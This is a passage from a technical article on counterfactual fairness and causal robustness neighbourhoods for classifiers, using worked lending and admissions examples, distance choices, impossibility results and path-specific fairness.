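This band has width τ + 2Δ‖c‖. The fairness part, τ, doesn't depend on the radius Δ, while the robustness part, 2Δ‖c‖, shrinks to zero as the radius does. At a radius of 0.05, the band for the lender's first rule has width 1 + 0.1 = 1.1, nearly all of it from the difference between twins. The band for the second rule has width 0.22, all of it from small changes.

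If we instead cap each noise term separately, ‖c‖ becomes the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients, because the worst change then pushes every term to its limit at once.

In a plot of X₁ against X₂, the unfair area is a strip along the line where the score equals b. A point's distance from that line is the difference between its score and b, divided by the length of the classifier's weight vector, which is √2 for the first rule. Among people with S = 0, the strip extends 0.74 into the refused side and only 0.04 into the approved side. Among people with S = 1, these distances are reversed.

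In their earlier paper on algorithmic recourse, Ehyaei and colleagues describe the area where twins get different answers as a symmetric strip containing everyone close enough to the line, whatever their value of S. The strip includes too many people, because someone with S = 1 who just misses the cut-off has a twin with an even lower score, and the lender refuses both. For the first rule, it would contain 58% of the population instead of 34%. The AAAI paper corrects this by including only one side of the line for each value of S. Its printed condition is right when S raises the score, but the sides need to be swapped when S lowers it.

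The AAAI paper proposes a simple repair based on this band, in which the lender also approves anyone whose twin it already approves. Under the first rule, this adds the people with S = 0 and U₂ between 0 and 1, about 17% of the population. It also resolves the unfairness for their twins, another 17%. The lender then approves everyone with U₂ above 0, so all twins get the same answer. But people with U₂ close to 0 are still vulnerable to small changes, and at a radius of 0.05 the unfair area is about 4%. Ehyaei and colleagues say that changing labels can remove counterfactual unfairness but can't make the answer constant throughout a neighbourhood.

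### Which features a fair linear classifier may use

With a radius of zero, only the fairness part of the band remains, and it disappears when τ = 0. So a linear classifier is counterfactually fair if S has no total effect on its score. The reverse is also true in the two-feature model. If τ isn't zero, the band has positive width, and normally distributed noise always puts some people inside it. (The AAAI paper's own proof of the reverse infers that twins have equal scores from the fact that they get equal answers. That doesn't follow, but the band gives a sound argument for the same result.)

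The condition on τ is right, but Ehyaei and colleagues interpret it too strongly when they say that such a classifier "relies solely on a subset of variables that are non-descendants of S". A descendant of S is a feature that S affects, directly or through other features. The rule X₁ + 2X₂ > 1 uses two descendants of S, X₁ and X₂, but is still fair because the effects of S cancel.

Kusner and colleagues proved in 2017 that a classifier using only non-descendants is counterfactually fair. They called this the most straightforward way to get counterfactual fairness, and noted that any function of the noise terms is fair too. *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (2018) likewise allows a fair predictor to use affected features, but only through their noise terms.

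The difference matters because S may affect every feature or nearly every one. In the two-feature model, a lender restricted to non-descendants would have no features to use and would have to give everyone the same answer. *Counterfactually Fair Representation* (2023) raises this problem and proposes a method that uses all the features, with a proof that it is fair. *Counterfactually Fair Conformal Prediction* (2025) lists that method, the removal of descendants, and a method by Zhou and colleagues that averages the predictions for a person and their twin, weighted by how likely each value of the protected attribute is. The person and their twin get the same result because the weighted average is the same for both.

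Using S can help as well. If the lender puts weights w₁ and w₂ on the two features and no weight on S, the fairness condition is 2w₁ − w₂ = 0. The only fair scores are then multiples of X₁ + 2X₂, which always include U₁. If U₂ predicts repayment and U₁ does not, including U₁ only adds error. If the lender also uses S, it can compute X₁ + X₂ − S, which equals U₂.

Removing descendants does have one advantage over cancelling the effects of S, because it only requires knowing which features S affects, not by how much. If S really raised X₁ by 2.1 instead of 2, it would lower X₂ by 1.1, and the total effect on X₁ + 2X₂ would be −0.1. About 1.6% of people would then get a different answer from their twin.

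In their later work on distributionally robust optimisation, Ehyaei and colleagues state the condition as zero total effect and leave out the claim about non-descendants. They impose it when the protected attribute has an unlimited range. Any nonzero total effect could then make twins' scores differ by an arbitrarily large amount, and the worst-case loss would be unbounded.

For nonlinear classifiers, Castiglione and colleagues use a local version of the condition. They multiply the rate at which the output changes with each feature by the rate at which that feature changes with the protected attribute, and add the products. In a linear model with no weight on S, this sum is τ. They prove that a classifier is unfair if the sum is too far from zero, but a sum of zero doesn't prove that it's fair. For example, suppose a lender approves anyone with X₁ above 1 in the nonlinear model with X₁ =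 2S² + U₁. For an applicant with S = 0, the slope of 2S² is zero, so the sum is zero. But the X₁ of the applicant's twin with S = 1 is higher by 2, so the two will often get different answers.

### When causal robustness covers changes to the recorded features

Suppose the answer is the same throughout a causal neighbourhood. To work out what this guarantees about the recorded features, we need to know how large a change in noise corresponds to a given change in those features.

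In the two-feature model, U₁ = X₁ − 2S and U₂ = X₂ − S + X₁. If someone alters X₁ by a and X₂ by b and leaves S alone, U₁ changes by a and U₂ by a + b. The change in noise is at most about 1.62 times as large as the change in the record. So if the answer is constant on a causal neighbourhood of radius 0.05, no change to X₁ and X₂ smaller than 0.05 / 1.62, or about 0.031, can alter it.

The same argument works whenever the stretching is bounded. If, with S fixed, a change of size t in the recorded features moves the noise terms by at most K × t, then giving the same answer throughout a causal neighbourhood of radius Δ guarantees robustness to recorded changes of size up to Δ / K.

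The guaranteed radius is usually smaller than Δ, as the third rule in the table illustrates. Someone with U₂ = 1.06 scores 1.06, and no change of size 0.05 in the noise terms would lower the score to the cut-off of 1. But lowering X₁ and X₂ by 0.035 each, a change of size 0.05 in the record, reduces the score by 0.07 and turns the approval into a refusal.

How large K is depends on how strongly the unprotected features affect one another. For a linear model with two such features, one of which affects the other with coefficient k (taken as positive), it works out as

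K = (k + √(k² + 4)) / 2

If neither feature affects the other, k is 0 and K is 1, so changes in the record and in the noise have the same size. In the two-feature model, the coefficient is −1, so K is 1.62. In the model with gender, education and income, each unit of education adds two units of income, so K is 2.41. If we cap each feature and each noise term separately, the factor in that model is 3, which is why a cap of 0.1 on the recorded features needed a cap of 0.3 on the noise.

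This guarantee covers only the unprotected features. If a clerk enters the wrong value of S but leaves the rest of the record unchanged, the implied noise terms in the two-feature model change by 2.24, far more than the neighbourhood radius of 0.05. Under the third rule, that mistake would change the answer for 24% of people.

Some causal models have no single K that works for everyone. For example, if a feature equals its cause multiplied by its noise, the noise is the feature divided by the cause, so when the cause is close to zero, a small change in the record can correspond to a very large change in the noise.

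The nonlinear two-feature model has the same problem, because U₂ = X₂ − S + X₁² in that model, so the effect of changing X₁ grows with X₁. The local value of K is 1.62 for a person with X₁ = 0.5 and 5.19 for their twin, who has X₁ = 2.5. At a radius of 0.05, the guarantee therefore protects the person against recorded changes of up to about 0.03, but the twin only up to about 0.01.

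## What sets the size of the neighbourhood?

In the examples so far, we simply picked a radius Δ, such as 0.05. Who is in a neighbourhood also depends on which values of the protected attribute count as equivalent, how we measure the noise terms, and how much the causal equations magnify a change in those terms.

### How far the protected attribute can move

The radius does not limit how far the protected attribute can change, because every twin is at distance zero. For a continuous attribute such as age, the size of the neighbourhood therefore depends on the range of ages that the causal model allows.

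Suppose a lender's score rises by 0.01 for each year of age, including age's effects through other variables. If the model covers ages 18 to 90, the scores of a person's youngest and oldest twins differ by 0.72. If it stops at 65, they differ by 0.47. In their work on distributionally robust optimisation, Ehyaei and colleagues point out that the range is always finite in real datasets. Somebody still has to choose its limits, and the lender may have few customers near them from whom to estimate the equations.

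Under partial protection, only some values count as equivalent, such as marriage and civil partnership but not being single. Equivalent values are at distance 0 from each other, so if being single is at distance 1 from marriage, the triangle inequality puts it at distance 1 from civil partnership too. With a radius below 1, a married applicant's neighbourhood contains the twin in a civil partnership but not the single twin, so the lender may give the single twin a different answer. A radius above 1 also includes the single twin, though with Euclidean distance it allows smaller changes in noise around that twin than around the other two.

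Partial protection is awkward for age. Suppose we want people up to five years apart, and nobody else, to count as equivalent. Then 30 is at distance zero from 35, and 35 from 40, so by the triangle inequality 30 is also at distance zero from 40. Repeating this step puts all ages at distance zero from each other. The alternatives are to protect age completely or to divide it into bands, but with bands, two people born a day apart can fall on different sides of an edge.

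### Units, weights and stretching

The radius applies to the noise terms, which have units. If we measure income in hundreds of dollars instead of thousands, every difference in income noise becomes numerically ten times as large, so the same radius allows only a tenth as much change.

Dividing each noise term by its standard deviation solves this problem, but it also fixes how much each term counts relative to the others. If academic talent has a standard deviation of two years of schooling and earning talent one of $10,000, a year of schooling counts as much as $5,000. Anyone who wants a different ratio can add weights. In the weighted Euclidean distance √[Σ wⱼ(uⱼ − uⱼ′)²], giving a term a weight of 4 instead of 1 halves the largest change that the radius allows in it.

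The size of the neighbourhood also depends on how we combine the differences. In the lender's model with gender, education and income, changing the education noise by δ₂ and the income noise by δ₃ moves income by 2δ₂ + δ₃. The table shows how far the two recorded features can move within a radius of 0.1.

| Distance | Largest change in education | Largest change in income |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of the differences | 0.1 | 0.2 |
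| Euclidean | 0.1 | 0.22 |
| Largest single difference | 0.1 | 0.3 |

The gap between distance measures widens as the number of features grows. With 100 noise terms, capping each change at 0.1 allows a Euclidean distance of up to 1 and a sum of absolute changes of up to 10, so a radius that suits one measure may be far too large or small for another.

The choice of distance also affects how hard the neighbourhood is to check. Wurm (2024), in *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks*, studies networks built from piecewise linear units. Under the first and third distances, the neighbourhood has flat sides, and Wurm proves that whenever such a network's answer varies within it, there is a short piece of evidence of the failure that a computer can check quickly. The proof doesn't carry over to Euclidean distance.

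The causal equations then stretch the neighbourhood. We saw that a shift of 0.05 in the man's education noise moves his recorded features by 0.15 in total, because education raises income. Longer chains can stretch it much further. If five features form a chain in which each adds twice its value to the next, a shift of 0.05 in the first noise term moves the fifth feature by 0.8. If each adds half its value instead, the fifth moves by only 0.003.

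We could cancel the stretching with weights. In the lender's model, a change in education noise moves the recorded features by three times its own size, and a change in income noise moves them by its own size. With weights of 3 and 1 in the sum of differences, the shift of 0.05 would count as 0.15 again. The weighted distance is still a causal fair distance, since twins remain at distance zero. But Ehyaei and colleagues use the example to argue that a small difference in talent should count as small even when its effects add up, and the weights would prevent that.

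### When another category comes within reach

Suppose home ownership has no causes in the lender's model, and owners and non-owners are 1 apart. An owner's neighbourhood then includes non-owners only once the radius reaches 1. In their AAAI paper, Ehyaei and colleagues prove that a threshold like this exists whenever the unprotected categories are all some positive distance apart. Below the threshold, the neighbourhood contains only the small balls around the twins.

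The contents of the neighbourhood change abruptly when the radius reaches the threshold. If a lender approves all owners and refuses everyone else, its unfair area is zero at a radius of 0.99 and covers the whole population at a radius of 1.

The choice of distance measure determines how much the neighbourhood gains at the threshold. With Euclidean distance, an owner's neighbourhood at radius 1 gains only the non-owners whose other noise terms match the owner's exactly. As the radius Δ grows past 1, each of these points grows into a ball of radius √(Δ² − 1). If we cap each difference separately, whole balls of radius 1 appear at once. Further categories add further thresholds. Suppose self-employment is also a yes-or-no feature with values 1 apart, and the protected attribute has two values. With Euclidean distance, the neighbourhood then consists of two balls when the radius is below 1,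 six when it is between 1 and 1.41, and eight when it is larger.

### How far a person is from a different answer

So far we have chosen a radius and asked who is inside the neighbourhood. We can also start with a classifier and ask how large the radius can be before it gives a different answer somewhere in a particular person's neighbourhood.

Suppose the classifier compares a score f with a cut-off b, and two people's scores never differ by more than L times their causal fair distance:

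|f(v) − f(v′)| ≤ L × d(v, v′)

Let L be the Lipschitz constant of the score f, and let m = |f(v) − b| be the person's margin, the distance from their score to the cut-off b. Anyone closer to v than m/L has a score that differs from f(v) by less than m, so they are on the same side of the cut-off and get the same answer.

The person from the two-feature model with S = 0, X₁ = 0.5 and X₂ = 0.2 scores 0.9 under X₁ + 2X₂, which is 0.1 below the cut-off of 1. This score equals −U₁ + 2U₂, so L is √5, or about 2.24, and the answer is constant within a distance of 0.1 / 2.24, or about 0.045. Under X₁ + X₂ − S, which equals U₂, the person scores 0.7 and L is 1, so the answer is constant within a distance of 0.3.

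The score X₁ + X₂ has no finite L, because twins are at distance zero but have different scores. If all the twins get the same answer, we can still get a bound by measuring L with S held fixed and using the smallest margin among them. For example, someone with U₂ = −0.5 scores −0.5 or 0.5 depending on S. The lender refuses both twins, the smaller margin is 0.5 and L is 1, so the answer is the same everywhere within distance 0.5 of this person.

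*Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (Leino, Wang and Fredrikson, 2021) gives a version for more than two answers, where the model scores each answer and returns the one with the highest score. Within a distance ε, the top answer's score can fall by at most ε times its Lipschitz constant, and any other answer's score can rise by at most ε times that score's Lipschitz constant. If the top score exceeds every other score by more than these two amounts combined, the answer can't change within that distance.

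The bound for a single score is exact if the score is linear in the noise terms, but usually cautious otherwise. The version for several answers can be cautious even for linear scores, because it is calculated as if the winner's score falls and the rival's rises as fast as possible at the same time. Leino and colleagues give a tighter variant, which limits how fast the lead can shrink. A neural network takes the recorded features as inputs, so its Lipschitz constant in the noise terms has to include how much the causal model stretches a change in noise. In the lender's model, such a change can move education and income by up to 2.41 times its size. A network with a constant of 1 in the recorded features may therefore have a constant as high as 2.41 in the noise terms, and a margin of 0.1 then guarantees a radius of only about 0.041.

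### Why no useful classifier passes everywhere

We would like the answer to be constant within each person's neighbourhood. If the noise terms vary continuously, then for any positive radius, however small, this is possible only if the classifier gives everyone the same answer.

To prove it, suppose the classifier approves one person and refuses another. Twins are in each other's neighbourhoods and must get the same answer, so we can describe each person by their unprotected noise terms alone. We assume the space of possible noise values is connected, meaning here that any two possible people are joined by a continuous path of possible people. We follow the path from the approved person towards the refused one and stop at the point p where the unbroken run of approvals ends.

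If the classifier approves p, there are refusals arbitrarily close ahead of it, since otherwise the run of approvals would continue past p. If it refuses p, there are approvals arbitrarily close behind. Either way, p's neighbourhood contains both answers. The argument works even if each person has a different radius, as long as every radius is positive.

The argument fails at radius zero because p's neighbourhood then contains only p and its twins. Any function of the unprotected noise terms meets the requirement, including the rule that approves everyone with U₂ above 1.

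The same difficulty arises in ordinary robustness. Leino and colleagues observe that no model can be robust at every point "unless the model is entirely degenerate". This is more troubling for a fairness requirement, because individual fairness is supposed to hold for everybody, whereas an engineer can accept that a few odd images will confuse a network.

### Four ways to relax the requirement

One option is to tolerate some failures and use the unfair area to measure how common they are. Ehyaei and colleagues test their classifiers at radii of 0.05, 0.01 and 0. The table shows how much the radius matters for three of our rules in the two-feature model.

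| Approve if | Δ = 0 | Δ = 0.01 | Δ = 0.05 | Δ = 0.5 | Δ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X₁ + X₂ > 1 | 34% | 35% | 37% | 62% | 82% |
| X₁ + 2X₂ > 1 | 0% | 0.7% | 3.6% | 35% | 64% |
| X₁ + X₂ − S > 1 | 0% | 0.5% | 2.4% | 24% | 48% |

Only the first rule treats twins differently, and at small radii it clearly fails for more people than the other two. At a radius of 1, all three rules fail for about half the population or more, mostly because so many people are within reach of the cut-off. A large unfair area is therefore weak evidence of discrimination unless the radius is small.

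The second option relies on gaps in the data. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) found that in four image datasets, the distance between pictures with different labels is much larger than the changes attackers usually make. The paper proves that for such data, some classifier is both accurate and robust on every example, because it can change its answer in the empty space between classes. Leino and colleagues show that two examples must be more than 2ε apart if they get different answers and each answer stays constant within ε of its example. Otherwise, their neighbourhoods would overlap.

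Data on loan applicants are less likely to have such gaps. Two people with nearly the same education and income may differ in whether they repay, and the causal fair distance places still more people close together. For example, a man who repaid may be at distance zero from a woman who defaulted. Even if the existing records had a gap, a new applicant could fall into it.

The third option is to abstain. Leino and colleagues add an extra answer, "can't certify", which counts as agreeing with all the others. They then require only that no two people within ε of each other get different ordinary answers. Under the rule that approves anyone with U₂ above 1, a lender could meet this requirement for ε = 0.05 by referring everyone within 0.025 of the cut-off, about 1.2% of applicants, to a loan officer.

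This works well for images, because a picture isn't harmed when the network declines to label it. But a referral is an outcome for an applicant, since it takes time and the officer may be biased. If we count referral as a third answer, the proof applies again, because an applicant just inside the referral band has a neighbour just outside it.

The last option is to return a score that changes smoothly. *Individual Fairness Revisited* (Yeom and Fredrikson, 2020) does this with randomised smoothing, which runs the original classifier on many noisy copies of an input and reports how often each answer comes up. Adding normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of about 0.4 to U₂ turns the rule that approves anyone above 1 into an approval probability. Applicants whose U₂ values differ by 0.05 then have approval probabilities that differ by at most 0.05.

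That guarantee covers the probabilities, and the lender loses it by approving everyone above 50%. Yeom and Fredrikson point this out, as does Räz (2023) in *Gerrymandering Individual Fairness*. To keep it, the lender would have to use the score to set something that can vary smoothly, such as the size of the loan, or approve applicants by lottery. In a lottery, someone with U₂ = 1.4, well above the old cut-off, would still have a 16% chance of refusal.

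### Who chooses the distance and the radius?

In *Bridging Causality*, Ehyaei and colleagues assume that domain experts supply a distance for each noise term. They write that people usually set the radius by trying different values until the neighbourhood covers the cases they consider similar, which at best gives an upper bound on the right radius.

Another approach is to learn a distance from judgements about particular people. Ehyaei and colleagues compare three kinds of judgement: the exact distance between two people, a yes or no on whether two people are close, and a choice of which of two people is closer to a third. For each kind, they measured how often the learned distance correctly placed pairs from Adult, the census dataset, inside or outside the neighbourhood. With a radius of 0.1, exact distances gave 95% accuracy, yes-or-no labels 82% and three-way comparisons 62%. With a radius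 of 0.2, the three-way comparisons reached 81%. A causal model generated all the judgements, so the experiment doesn't include the disagreements and mistakes of real judges.

People can easily judge whether Anna is more like Ben or more like Carla. *Operationalizing Individual Fairness via Gradient Descent and Bradley-Terry Models* (2026) learns a distance from such three-way comparisons, with proven guarantees, while allowing for some randomness in people's judgments. But these comparisons don't establish whether Anna is similar enough to either Ben or Carla to deserve the same answer, so somebody still has to choose the radius.

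*Elicited Adaptation* (2026) asks the yes-or-no question directly. Ten annotators from each community judged 500 pairs of defendants from records that the news organisation ProPublica had compiled on reoffending. They had to say whether the two were "similarly situated", meaning comparable enough that significantly different risk scores would be unfair. The researchers then fitted a distance d to the majority verdicts, using

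probability of "similarly situated" = 1 / (1 + e^(−5(1 − d)))

This probability is 99% at distance 0, 50% at distance 1 and 8% at distance 1.5. The radius is therefore always 1, and the fit scales the distance so that about half of the verdicts at distance 1 are "similar". In a second task, people saw pairs within that radius and judged whether the gap between the two scores was acceptable. The two tasks separately measure how close two people must be to count as similar and how much their scores may differ. John and colleagues also use separate thresholds for these two quantities in individual fairness.

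People can also help decide which features belong in the distance. *Which Demographic Features Are Relevant for Individual Fairness Evaluation* (2025) proposes an experiment in which crowdworkers see pairs of defendants who are alike according to a similarity function but received very different risk scores. Each worker sees only the features the function uses and judges whether the difference in scores is fair. Comparing the judgments for functions with and without race would indicate whether race should count.

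All these judges would see recorded features. The man in the lender example, with education 1 and income 1, has a twin with education 0 and income −2. Many people would probably not call the two similarly situated, at least not without an explanation of the causal model. If the distance is fitted to such judgments, twins are no longer at distance zero, and the distance no longer guarantees counterfactual fairness.

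Yeom and Fredrikson reverse the procedure by taking a finished model and looking for the smallest distance under which it is already individually fair. They reason that judging a distance may be easier than inventing one. If any distance is allowed, the smallest is just the difference between the model's own outputs, from which we learn nothing new. So they consider only distances that weight each feature separately. For a linear score, they prove that the smallest such distance is a sum of feature differences, each weighted by the absolute value of that feature's coefficient. Smaller weights would not work, because we can always find two people whose differences all push the score in the same direction.

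The result depends on whether we use the recorded features or the mixed space, which keeps the observed S and replaces the other features with their noise terms. The table gives the weights for our three scores.

| Score | Weights on S, X₁, X₂ | Weights on S, U₁, U₂ |
|---|---|---|
| X₁ + X₂ | 0, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 1 |
| X₁ + 2X₂ | 0, 1, 2 | 0, 1, 2 |
| X₁ + X₂ − S | 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 1 |

A regulator who saw only the recorded features would clear the first score and object to the third. In the mixed space, the weight on S is the size of its total effect, so the regulator would correctly object to the first score and clear the third. The other weights show what the lender treats as relevant. For example, the second score gives a difference in U₂ twice as much weight as an equal difference in U₁.

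Every model is individually fair under some distance, so the method only helps if somebody is prepared to reject the result. Räz shows that individual fairness may require very little, depending on the distance. If all distances are zero, everyone must get the same answer. At the other extreme, the features identify each person uniquely and any two people are at distance 1. If outcomes can't differ by more than 1, every predictor is then individually fair, including one built to disadvantage a particular group.

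A causal fair distance rules out this second extreme, because twins must be at distance zero and a small enough change in noise must give a small distance. But someone could multiply any causal fair distance by a million without violating either condition. Dwork and colleagues' bound then still requires equal treatment for twins but allows almost any difference between other people. Shrinking the radius to almost nothing has much the same effect.

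Räz also shows that a fixed distance leaves room for manipulation. Suppose two groups have equal shares of applicants scoring above 0.5, but the first group has a larger share at every score between 0.4 and 0.5. An employer could lower all the scores in that range to 0.4 and subtract 0.1 from every higher score. No two scores would be further apart than before, so the predictor would still be individually fair, but the first group's average score would fall more than the second's. In our two-feature model, this wouldn't work against people with one value of S if the original score treated twins alike, because such a score depends only on the noise terms, whose distribution is the same for both values. It could still work against people from a particular district.

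### When the neighbourhood is too large

A neighbourhood can also be so large that it includes people who ought to get different answers. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) notes that the standard definition of robustness assumes every permitted change preserves the correct label. When that assumption fails, a classifier that gives the same answer throughout the neighbourhood must be wrong about someone, a fault known as excessive invariance. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, 2019) reported that training image classifiers for robustness made this fault more common.

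Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, tested how often limited changes to an image of a handwritten digit could make people read a different digit. They altered 100 images, limiting how much each pixel could change. With pixel values from 0 to 1, their automated search succeeded for 21% of images at a limit of 0.3 and 37% at 0.4. When people made the changes by hand, the figures were 26% and 88%, so a slightly larger neighbourhood contained many more images with a different correct label.

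They then tested a network certified for the limit of 0.4. For 87% of test images, it provably gave the right label and kept it under every permitted change. On the altered images, its labels matched those of human readers 60% of the time for the automated changes and 12% for the handmade ones. The proof was correct, but the network's label often did not change when the differences mattered.

In the lender example, suppose people repay exactly when U₂ is above 1. The rule X₁ + X₂ − S > 1 is then never wrong, but according to the earlier table its unfair area is 2.4% at a radius of 0.05 and 48% at a radius of 1. The unfair area consists of people whose neighbourhoods contain both someone who would repay and someone who wouldn't. The lender could reduce it only by giving some people the wrong answer.

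The largest safe radius also varies from person to person. Someone with U₂ = 3 can have a radius of almost 2 before the neighbourhood includes anyone who would default, while someone with U₂ = 1.01 can have only 0.01. A single radius for everybody will be too small for the first or too large for the second.

An ideal distance would place everyone who shares a person's correct answer closer to that person than anyone who doesn't. Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing such a distance is as hard as constructing a perfect classifier, because with it we could label any new case correctly by copying the label of its nearest labelled example. A lender, for instance, could predict whether any new applicant would repay by checking whether the most similar past applicant did.

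Shrinking the radius to zero removes the problem for changes in noise, but not for twins. If sex affects the risk of a disease, a patient and their twin may need different diagnoses, in which case a classifier that gives both the same diagnosis is wrong about one of them. In lending, treating the twins alike might be right even if only one would repay, because that difference might itself result from discrimination. Whether twins should be treated alike depends on which effects of the protected attribute the decision should ignore.

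## Which effects of the protected attribute should the neighbourhood include?

A counterfactual twin differs from the original person in everything the protected attribute affects, and some of those effects may be legitimate grounds for a decision. In autumn 1973, the University of California, Berkeley admitted 44.3% of the men who applied for graduate study but only 34.6% of the women. Each department admitted men and women at about the same rate, but women more often applied to the most selective departments. If sex influences people's choice of department, a woman who applied to a selective department may have a male twin who applied to a less selective one. Counterfactual fairness would require Berkeley to give both the same answer.

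Chiappa and Gillam (2018), in *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness*, write that the effect of gender through department choice isn't unfair. *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* describes this as a judgement call, though one many analysts would accept. It also quotes the researchers who first analysed the figures. They thought that socialisation and education had steered women towards crowded fields.

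### Changing the attribute along some paths only

A path is a chain of causal arrows from the protected attribute to the decision. Chiappa and Gillam call a decision path-specifically fair to someone if it would have been the same had that person's attribute been different along the unfair paths and kept its actual value along the others.

A counterfactual can give one cause two values at once, each acting along a different path. Nabi and Shpitser (2017), in *Fair Inference on Outcomes*, illustrate this with smoking, which exposes people to both nicotine and smoke. Someone wearing a nicotine patch is exposed to nicotine like a smoker but to smoke like a non-smoker. If M is a feature between the attribute and the outcome Y, they write this kind of counterfactual as Y(s′, M(s)), the outcome with the attribute set to s′ but M left as it would be under s. Their fairness condition limits the average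 size of such effects across a population, whereas a neighbourhood needs the counterfactual for each individual.

To find someone's path-specific twin, we infer their noise terms as before and then recompute the features in causal order. Each equation uses the attribute's new value if the arrow from the attribute is unfair, and its actual value if the arrow is fair.

In the lender's model, gender affects income directly and through education:

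E = G + U₂, I = G + 2E + U₃

The man with education 1 and income 1 has U₂ = 0 and U₃ = −2. Suppose the lender thinks that employers underpay women, and counts only the direct effect on income as unfair. His path-specific twin keeps education 1, and her income is 0 + 2 × 1 − 2 = 0. With two arrows to classify, he has four possible twins, all recorded as women:

| Effects of gender counted as unfair | Twin's education | Twin's income |
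|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1 | 1 |
| The direct effect on income | 1 | 0 |
| The effect on education | 0 | −1 |
| Both | 0 | −2 |

The first is the woman we get by changing only the recorded gender, and the last is the full twin. A lender that approves anyone with an income of at least 0 would approve the first two and refuse the others.

### A neighbourhood around path-specific twins

Ehyaei and colleagues build their neighbourhood around full twins. No one seems to have published a version for path-specific twins, so the one below combines the two ideas.

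We can't simply reuse the causal fair distance. The woman with education 1 and income 0 has U₂ = 1, because women average 0 on education, while the man has U₂ = 0. The causal fair distance between them is therefore 1, so a neighbourhood around the man with a radius less than 1 would leave her out.

The solution is to move the fair effects into the noise terms. If gender's effect on education is fair, we define W₂ = G + U₂ and write the model as

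E = W₂, I = G + 2E + U₃

Gender no longer affects education in this altered model, so the full twins here are the path-specific twins of the original model. If we measure distance with W₂ and U₃, the man is at distance 0 from the woman with education 1 and income 0, and at distance 1 from his full twin in the original model.

The neighbourhood is still the union of small balls, now around the path-specific twins. An answer that is constant on this neighbourhood is both path-specifically fair and robust. The robustness is the same as before, because changing W₂ by 0.05 with gender held fixed has the same effect as changing U₂ by 0.05.

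Counting fewer effects as unfair therefore moves part of the neighbourhood without making it smaller. The man still has one female twin with a ball around her, but the twin has different features.

### Effects that cancel

A classifier can treat full twins alike and still be unfair along a particular path. In the two-feature model, X₁ = 2S + U₁ and X₂ = S − X₁ + U₂, and the rule that approves anyone with X₁ + 2X₂ above 1 always gives full twins the same answer. The attribute S affects this score along three paths, and the effect along each is the product of the coefficients on its arrows:

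- S → X₁ → score: 2 × 1 = 2
- S → X₁ → X₂ → score: 2 × (−1) × 2 = −4
- S → X₂ → score: 1 × 2 = 2

The three effects add up to zero. But suppose X₂ is a credit rating, and raters add a point for everyone with S = 1. Suppose S affects X₁ through people's choice of career, which the lender regards as legitimate. Then only the arrow from S to X₂ is unfair, and a change along it moves the score by 2.

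The table shows this for the person with S = 0, X₁ = 0.5 and X₂ = 0.2. The path-specific distance uses X₁ and U₂ because the fair effect of S on X₁ now counts as part of the person.

| | S | X₁ | X₂ | Causal fair distance | Path-specific distance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The person | 0 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Full twin | 1 | 2.5 | −0.8 | 0 | 2 | 0.9 |
| Path-specific twin | 1 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 2 | 0 | 2.9 |

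The lender refuses the person and the full twin but approves the path-specific twin. About 29% of the population get a different answer than their path-specific twins do. At a radius of 0.05, the unfair area is 3.6% with full twins and about 32% with path-specific ones.

Whether this matters depends on which of the three paths we consider unfair. Someone who regards every effect of S as unfair will not object, because the score contains only noise terms, but someone who accepts the career effect will object that the lender is using that effect to hide the raters' bias.

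The lender could subtract the extra point and approve anyone with X₁ + 2(X₂ − S) above 1. Path-specific twins then get the same score, but full twins' scores differ by 2 because of the career effect. So neither kind of fairness implies the other.

This repair also relies on cancellation, using S directly, with an effect of −2, to offset the +2 from the biased rating. Requiring a zero effect along each unfair path separately would forbid the lender from making this correction. It makes more sense to add up the effects along all the unfair paths, including any direct use of S by the classifier.

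Chiappa and Gillam's method makes the same kind of correction by inferring each person's noise terms and recomputing their features with the attribute set to a baseline value along the unfair arrows. In the rater example, if S = 0 is the baseline, it subtracts one point from the rating of everyone with S = 1. Chiappa and Gillam point out that this keeps the legitimate information in a biased feature, which averaging the feature out would lose.

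### When the requirement links too many people

Path-specific twins can cause problems that full twins don't. Suppose again that only the direct effect of gender on income is unfair in the lender's model, but that the lender may use gender openly, perhaps to favour women. *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues, 2022) mentions a similar combination in college admissions, where a committee practises affirmative action but guards against cultural bias in tests.

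If using gender openly is fair, the twin should still be recorded as a man. A man with education 1 and income 1 must then get the same answer as a man with education 1 and income 0. By the same reasoning, the man with income 0 must get the same answer as one with income −1, and so on down the scale, so no income cut-off can meet the requirement. The lender can avoid this by first applying the requirement to its score, with twins recorded as women, and then adding any deliberate bonus.

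A similar chain appears when a fair effect of gender multiplies another cause. Suppose education raises income only for men, so that I = G × E + U₃, and only gender's effect on education is unfair. A man with education 1 and income 1 has a female twin with education 0 and income 0. Her own male twin isn't the man we started with. He has education 1 but income 0, because he keeps her return on education, which is zero. Repeating the two steps leads to men with incomes of −1, −2 and so on, all of whom must get the same answer. Moving fair effects into the noise terms therefore works only if those effects are added to the effects of other causes.

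Nilforoshan and colleagues found a more general version of the problem. They imagine a college that sees only each applicant's race and test score, and they don't assume that a record determines the noise terms. A student with a given score might have had any of several scores if their race had been different along the unfair path. The college must admit these counterfactual students at the same average rate as the original student.

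The record with the highest chance of admission has no counterfactual version with a higher chance, so the average over its versions can match its own chance only if every version has that same chance. If the versions cover every possible score in the other group, the college must admit that whole group at one rate. Every student in the first group has counterfactual versions in the second, so the college must admit them at that rate too, which amounts to a lottery. If the college also recorded age, which race doesn't affect, it could select on age but still not on test scores.

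The result doesn't hold if changing race always shifts the score by the same number of points. The college can then set cut-offs for the two groups that differ by that number. In the lender's linear model, additive noise gives this kind of constant shift, so a fair classifier can still distinguish between applicants. Nilforoshan and colleagues expect such regular effects to be the exception in practice.

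### Who decides which paths are unfair?

Nabi and Shpitser say this question has to be answered separately for each domain. An employer might reasonably use a physical fitness test to choose construction workers but not accountants, even though gender affects the results in the same way. The causal model would be identical for both jobs, so we can't get the answer from the model. They say that human intuition is the gold standard for judging fairness, but they give no procedure for when people's intuitions differ.

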